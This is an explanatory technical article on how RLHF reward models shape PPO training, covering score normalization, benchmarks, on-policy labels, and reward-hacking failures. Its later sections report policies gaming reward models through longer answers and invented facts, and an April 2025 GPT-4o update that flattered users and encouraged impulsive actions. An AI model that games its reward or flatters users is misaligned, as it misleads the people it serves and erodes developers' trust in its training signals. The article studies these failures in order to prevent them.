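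Normalization can't change which answers a reward model separates. Dividing the wide and narrow models' scores by their own standard deviations gives both sets a variance of 1, but the wide model still puts B about 2 points above A, while the narrow model puts B only 0.07 above A and C about 7 above both. At the start of training, the true reward would rise about 20 times more slowly with the narrow model. A batch of 16 answers would also have a 72% chance of not including C, and the narrow model would then give the policy almost nothing to learn from.

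Dividing the scores by their overall standard deviation also preserves the relative differences in spread between prompts. If the scores spread over 2 points on one prompt and over 0.02 on another, the ratio stays at 100 to 1 because both are divided by the same number.

GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt's answers, which evens this out but can amplify noise. If two answers score 0.500 and 0.501, the division makes this meaningless difference affect training as much as a large one would. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) left out the division so that a reward expressed as a probability would keep its scale. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on a set of math problems, about as much as it did when trained with rewards based on the answer key. They left out the division in every run, so the result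 doesn't show whether doing so helped.

Razin and colleagues found these differences even after putting their reward models on a common scale. In preliminary experiments, multiplying the rewards didn't change the trends either. Their explanation is that when the true gradient is tiny, an estimate from a few samples is mostly noise, and scaling up the rewards scales up the noise too.

### A benchmark with a closer link to PPO?

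Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) claim that a newer benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench*, predicts PPO results better. It tests whether reward models can tell which of two answers suits a particular user. Both answers are generally good, but one meets that user's criteria and the other avoids them. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, was right at most 76% of the time.

The team then used six reward models to train a small Qwen policy with PPO, and a larger Qwen model graded the results against each user's criteria. The rank correlation between benchmark score and policy quality was 0.37. For two earlier personalized benchmarks, it was 0.03 and 0.14.

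That correlation is higher, but it is weak evidence because a random ordering of six models would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues argue that their rankings are reliable because each accuracy figure comes from roughly 1,000 pairs. Using that many pairs makes each reward model's score more precise, but the ranking still includes only six reward models.

The benchmark also had an advantage over the other two because it used the same user criteria as the grader. That makes it a fair choice for someone training a policy on those criteria. This advantage also suggests that general benchmarks struggle to predict PPO results because they have to represent every policy, prompt set and goal, while a PPO run has only one of each.

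### Comparisons that help where the policy is

The source of the comparisons seems to matter more for PPO than most improvements to a benchmark score. Ivison and colleagues trained reward models on 60,908 comparisons from each of four datasets and ran PPO with each model. The resulting policies averaged 62.2 with UltraFeedback, 58.7 with Nectar (another AI-labeled set), 57.9 with HH-RLHF and 57.3 with StackExchange. The 4.9-point range is about eight times the gain from using a reward model five times larger. Each PPO run also took its prompts from the same dataset as the comparisons, so some of the difference may come from better prompts instead of better labels.

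A developer who already has a large public dataset may not have to replace it. The Pythia experiment replaced UltraFeedback pairs with on-policy pairs while keeping the number of prompts fixed. Replacing half of the pairs brought nearly three quarters of the possible improvement in accuracy on the policy's answers and barely reduced accuracy on UltraFeedback's. Replacing the other half added only 2 points on the policy's answers and lost 13 on UltraFeedback's. A mixture therefore looks like a better use of labeling money than either source alone, at least for a small model with a simulated judge.

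Sampling from the policy also puts labels on the comparisons that affect training most. In the example with answers A, B and C, about 92% of sampled pairs with two different answers would compare A with B. A reward model learns from these pairs to put a wide gap between the scores of the two common answers. A dataset of answers from other models might mostly compare C with A or B, because stronger models write C more often. A reward model trained on such data could learn that C is best and do well on a benchmark, yet fail to score B much higher than A.

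The prompts should come from the pool that PPO will use, and the policy's answers to each prompt should differ in quality. If the answers are all equally good or equally bad, people can only record a tie or guess. A correct reward model would give those answers the same score, so labeling them cannot create useful variance.

Before starting a full PPO run, a developer can test a reward model on answers from the policy it will train. The developer samples several answers to each intended prompt, has people compare about 1,000 pairs, and measures the reward model's accuracy and the spread of its scores within each prompt. The accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish the reward models at the two ends of the Pythia experiment (58.7% and 66.0%), which ranked in the opposite order on the benchmark-style test.

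The check goes out of date as the policy improves. Suppose PPO with the wide reward model succeeds and the policy now gives answer B 96% of the time, with A and C at 2% each. The variance falls from 0.204 to 0.016, and training slows. The many answers that the reward model counts as B may differ in ways people care about, but it scores them all 0.9. It can learn to score them differently only from new comparisons between them.

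## What PPO does with a poor reward model

PPO training is slow when the reward model gives most of the policy's answers nearly the same score. A reward model that gives answers clearly different scores, but for the wrong reasons, can do more harm, because PPO soon moves the policy towards answers that people don't want. Developers have documented several such failures since 2023. The causes differ, and more preference comparisons would have prevented only some of the failures.

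### Reward that rises while answers don't improve

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) documents what a failed PPO run looks like. The Fudan team, which later used ten reward models to find bad labels in HH-RLHF, hired annotators to label 39,000 pairs of Chinese answers and trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 30,000 of them. The team then ran plain PPO, without the safeguards it tested later.

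The average reward rose and the training losses converged smoothly, so the run looked healthy. But when people and GPT-4 judged the answers, those with higher rewards were not reliably better. The policy had settled into fixed ways of writing that the reward model overrated, which Zheng and colleagues call "pattern collapse".

The reward model's faults were visible before PPO began, in the test comparisons where its scores differed most from the annotators' preferences. In the Chinese data, the overrated answer was usually much longer and contained made-up facts. For a question about who the gymnast Zou Kai is, the reward model scored a long answer with the wrong birth year and birthplace well above a short, correct one. A second reward model, trained on 160,000 English comparisons from HH-RLHF, tended to score confident but inaccurate answers above ones that said information was lacking.

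A reward model that gives responses with invented details too high a score may lose little accuracy on a test set, but a policy that invents details on every prompt receives the undeserved reward every time.

Since the reward didn't reveal the collapse, Zheng and colleagues compared good and bad runs to find measurements that did:

- **KL divergence** from the SFT model climbed.
- **Answer length** grew.
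- **Perplexity** fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain the policy is about each next token, and a value of 2 means it is as uncertain as a coin toss. A fall means that the answers are becoming more predictable.

The spread of rewards also changed. It kept its shape while training was stable, then developed a long tail of unusually high scores.

A developer can track all of these warning signs without human judges, but they don't prove that something is wrong. Length and perplexity changed in much the same way early in every run, including the ones that stayed stable. A sharp change is a reason to stop and read some answers.

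The team then tested remedies. Dividing rewards by their running standard deviation made no real difference. Clipping did more. The team replaced each reward r with

clip( (r − mean) / standard deviation, −δ, δ )

which cuts off anything beyond δ standard deviations from the mean. With δ = 0.3, an answer five standard deviations above the mean earns no more than one 0.3 above it, so the policy gains nothing by chasing the long tail. Training became steadier, but the warning signs kept creeping upwards at this setting, so clipping may only have postponed the collapse.

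Only two constraints, a KL penalty and a bonus for variety in the policy's word choices, kept long runs stable. Changing one of the bonus's thresholds by 10% made training fail, so Zheng and colleagues recommend the KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.05. Anthropic had found that its own KL penalty did little, but it used a coefficient 50 times smaller.

The final recipe, PPO-max, combines the penalty with clipped rewards and several other safeguards, and it ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing. People preferred the PPO-max policy to the SFT model by 62% to 5% on English prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and by 44% to 30% on ordinary requests. The safeguards kept the policy near answers for which the reward model's scores were still useful, but they did not correct the reward model itself.

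### Longer answers

Length is the best-studied shortcut. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies with PPO using three kinds of preference data. For WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. For StackExchange, the preferences came from upvotes. For RLCD, a language model wrote the preferred and rejected answers under different instructions, such as a request to be unhelpful.

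To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the team sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bin. If a reward model scored answers only by length, at 0.01 points per token, adding 130 tokens would raise the average reward by 1.3, but answers of the same length would score no better than before.

| | WebGPT | StackExchange | RLCD |
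|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is somewhat uncertain because few answers from before PPO were similar in length to those from after it. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and the share was 15%.

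The last row is the most troubling. Here Singhal and colleagues discarded the reward model and used

1 − | length / target − 1 |

as the reward. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, an answer of exactly that length earns 1, while one of 78 or 234 tokens earns 0.5. This reward says nothing about what an answer contains, yet PPO with it did about as well as PPO with a reward model trained on up to 100,000 comparisons.

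The judge, a set of simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, may have favored long answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer text on WebGPT than the length-only policy did (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference, since repetitive padding is improbable under the SFT model, which forced the policy to become more descriptive to get longer. Without the penalty, the length-only policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD but hardly changed on StackExchange.

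The bias begins in the labels. In all three datasets, the preferred answer was slightly more likely to be the longer one, and newer datasets have the same tilt. Chang and colleagues measured it in three public sets while preparing Rufus-Air:

| Dataset | Average tokens, preferred answer | Average tokens, rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | 1,055 | 624 |
| HelpSteer3 | 439 | 373 |
| HH-RLHF | 79 | 73 |

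Some of the preference for longer answers is legitimate, because a longer answer can contain more useful information. But length is much easier for a reward model to learn than usefulness.

Singhal and colleagues tried to fix the length problem both during PPO and in the reward model's training. When they subtracted points for length during PPO, the reward did not rise on two of the three datasets. On the third, answers shrank from 94 tokens to 72, but the judge preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers only 44% of the time. Rescaling the rewards worked better on WebGPT, where answers averaged 128 tokens instead of 230 and the judge rated them almost as highly. No remedy worked on all three datasets, and in every successful run the answers were still longer than the SFT model's.

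They also balanced the comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The test overstates the loss of accuracy because its labels still favored longer answers, which lowered the accuracy of a model that ignored length. Even so, the drop suggests that the reward model had learned little besides length from 19,600 human comparisons. On RLCD, balancing hardly reduced the correlation. A form of data augmentation worked better, lowering the WebGPT correlation to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy.

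In September 2026, Chang and colleagues still thought Amazon's Rufus-Air needed a length penalty, because they had noticed answers growing longer over the earlier training stages without becoming correspondingly more useful. Their penalty lowers the score of an overlong answer only when that score is positive. This condition makes sense if the penalty shrinks scores towards zero, because shrinking a score of −4 would reward a bad answer for being long. They report no run without the penalty, and they used GRPO rather than PPO, so their results don't show how much the penalty helped or whether PPO would need the same one.

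### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Flattery is a harder shortcut to detect than length because it can't be found by counting words. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes much of the sycophancy in a ChatGPT update to the mix of reward signals. OpenAI scores each answer with several weighted signals, and the update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward flattery because it sometimes favors agreeable answers.

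Changing the weights can cause this even if no individual signal gets worse. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training moves the policy towards it.

More thumbs data wouldn't fix this, because it would only measure the 2-point preference for flattery more precisely. A thumbs-up also contains less information than a comparison. Someone who approves of a flattering answer usually hasn't seen the candid alternative, and the button doesn't record whether the person liked the advice or the praise.

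The episode fits what we would expect from optimizing a biased reward, but OpenAI's account doesn't prove that this was the cause. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment", and the same update included several other changes, including ones to memory and to how current the model's data was. OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time and no measurements of flattery before and after the update. It also doesn't name the reinforcement-learning algorithm or say whether a learned reward model produced the thumbs signal.

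The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, but that test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, so it shared a bias with the training signal. None of the standard evaluations measured flattery. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users' response was positive.

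OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, then restored the previous version of the model. It also promised to add tests for flattery to its release process. Its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update relied too much on short-term feedback and that OpenAI plans to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would require a different kind of data, which would probably take longer to collect.

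### Drift away from the labeled answers

A reward model can also start out accurate and become wrong because PPO changes the answers it has to score. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows why even a large number of comparisons might not prevent this.

Suppose, for example, that the true value of an answer x hundred words long is 4x − x², which peaks at 200 words. The starting policy writes between 50 and 150 words, and people compare pairs of its answers. In this range, the true value rises by an average of about 2 points per hundred words. A reward model that can represent only a straight line learns a slope of about 2, and even unlimited comparisons of the same kind would not change it.

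PPO then makes the answers longer. At 300 words, the true value is falling at a rate of 2 points per hundred words, but the reward model's score is still rising at the same rate. Comparisons between answers of 250 to 350 words would give the reward model a slope of about −2, which would be wrong for short answers, so no straight line fits both ranges.

A reward model able to represent the curve could learn it from the short answers alone, given enough of them. So with unlimited data, the failure occurs only if the policy moves away from the reward model's training data and the reward model is too simple to match people's preferences everywhere. Ackermann and colleagues assume that real reward models are too simple in this sense. That is plausible, but it's hard to know how much it matters for a model with billions of parameters, which may be limited more by its data.

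Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons after giving each one a new weight. If π is the current policy and π₀ the starting one, a comparison of answers y₁ and y₂ gets the weight

( π(y₁) · π(y₂) ) / ( π₀(y₁) · π₀(y₂) )

Each old comparison is weighted by the product of the factors by which PPO has changed the probabilities of its two answers. If PPO has made both answers three times as probable, for example, their comparison counts nine times as much. With these weights, the old data matches, on average, comparisons sampled from the current policy, so no new labels are needed.

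These weights can become very large, however. If PPO makes each token of a 50-token answer 10% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 117 times as probable, and a comparison of two such answers gets a weight of almost 14,000. A few comparisons can then outweigh all the rest. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest possible weight and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. Allowing weights up to 10 instead of 1 therefore requires about 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

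For language models, the team flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 14,000 into 1.01. Even a comparison that had become e^100 times less probable would keep about 90% of its original weight. The correction applied in the experiments was therefore much weaker than the theory's.

The results were good nevertheless. The SFT policy wrote about 278,000 pairs of answers, and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model served as the simulated judge. Training ran in three stages of 100,000 samples, with a newly weighted reward model for each later stage. The figures are win rates against the answers supplied with each dataset:

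| Policy and task | SFT | Ordinary PPO | Reweighting, three stages | New answers, synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% | 57.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% | 72.8% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% | — |
| Pythia 1B, short chat | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, short chat | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% | 60.8% |

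With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge for both labeling and testing, the win rate rose from 57.0% with ordinary PPO to 70.4%, so the gain doesn't depend on the Skywork model.

But much of the gain may come from a change to the KL penalty rather than from reweighting. The method measures divergence from the policy at the end of the previous stage instead of from the SFT model. In a separate set of single runs on summaries, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of the time, PPO with only this change won 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%. This change therefore accounts for about two thirds of the full method's 12-point gain.

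The remaining 4 points could be due to chance, since ordinary PPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across repeated runs. They could also come from retraining the reward model rather than from reweighting, because the main ablations include no run that retrains it with equal weights. The clearest support for reweighting comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional answers and a reward model with four hidden units. That experiment used the full weights, and the policy came close to the best possible reward while ordinary PPO stalled.

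The last column of the table shows a method that seems to address drift more directly by retraining the reward model on new answers from the current policy, with synthetic labels. Lang, Huang and Li introduced it in 2024 as part of Reward Learning on Policy. It did worse than ordinary PPO in three of the four settings. These results may understate how well the method works, since Ackermann and colleagues found no public code and had to reimplement it, and its results with Pythia 1B varied widely between runs.

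However, a poor result would be easy to explain, because the labels add no new human judgement even though the new answers come from the right policy. If the old reward model rewards padding, labels derived from it will probably do the same. In Anthropic's weekly updates, by contrast, crowdworkers judged the new answers.

Reweighting has a similar limit, because it gives no information about answers missing from the old data. If the SFT model writes some kind of answer once in a million attempts, a dataset of 278,000 pairs has a 57% chance of containing none. PPO may still find that kind of answer and train the model to write it constantly.

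### Pessimistic scores and ensembles

Another approach is to lower scores that the reward model has little evidence for, because PPO searches for the highest score, and some scores are high only by chance.

Suppose 100 rare kinds of answer all have a true value of 0, and each appears in only four comparisons with a typical answer. Each estimated value has a standard error of about 1, so the highest of the 100 estimates will be about 2.5 by chance. Suppose also that a common kind of answer, with 400 comparisons, has an estimated value of 1 and a standard error of 0.1. Ordinary training would favor the rare kind with the highest estimate. A pessimistic score that subtracts two standard errors is 0.5 for that rare kind and 0.8 for the common kind, so training on this score would favor the common kind.

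This protection depends on which answers the comparisons cover. A pessimistic score can guide a policy to the best of the well-covered answers, but it will usually steer the policy away from an excellent answer that the data barely covers. Pessimism therefore makes sense once labeling has finished. While labels are still coming in, uncertain answers are the ones most worth asking labelers about, and DeepMind's exploration procedure prioritizes them.

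For large reward models, disagreement within an ensemble can be used in place of the standard error. One of the methods Coste and colleagues tried was to take the lowest of five scores. Combined with a small KL penalty, this prevented the late decline in gold reward. The errors that caused the decline therefore differed, at least partly, from model to model.

Averaging reward models doesn't remove errors they all share. Suppose five reward models each overrate long answers by 2 points and also make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging their scores reduces that standard deviation to about 0.45, but the 2-point bias remains. Taking the lowest score doesn't reliably remove the bias either, and the models may agree too closely about long answers for their disagreement to reveal it.

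Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues put this conclusion in the title of a 2024 paper, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. Ackermann and colleagues argue that ensembles deal with inaccurate reward models but don't directly address the change in the policy's answers, and they suggest combining the two remedies. This might reduce both chance errors and drift, but it would not correct a preference for flattery present throughout the labels.

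### Which failures more comparisons would fix

More comparisons of the same kind help when the reward model's errors come from chance. Anthropic's check with two reward models, each trained on half the data, can reveal such errors.

Correcting a reward model's bias toward length or flattery requires new comparisons in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label. For length, these can be pairs of similar length in which one answer is more accurate. For flattery, they can pair a candid answer with a flattering one, judged by someone with no stake in the praise. Correcting for drift requires human judgements of the current policy's answers. Another 100,000 comparisons from the original source would leave all three problems largely unsolved.

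Other failures can be fixed without new labels. Zheng and colleagues found that their reward models reached almost their final accuracy after 200 of 1,000 training steps, about a fifth of a pass through the data. But PPO with the 200-step model gave unsatisfactory results. They fixed this by finishing training on the comparisons they already had, although the need for more training was not visible in the model's accuracy. Constraining the policy more strongly also helped with the collapse in their plain PPO runs, without any change to the reward model.

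A developer can also leave out prompts whose answers the reward model can't score accurately. When Chang and colleagues used every HH-RLHF prompt in the last stage of Rufus-Air, coding and instruction following got noticeably worse, so they filtered out the faulty examples. They also excluded instruction-following and tool-use prompts, because the reward model couldn't reliably detect whether an answer met complex constraints. In the final run, scores on the instruction-following and mathematics tests they monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.
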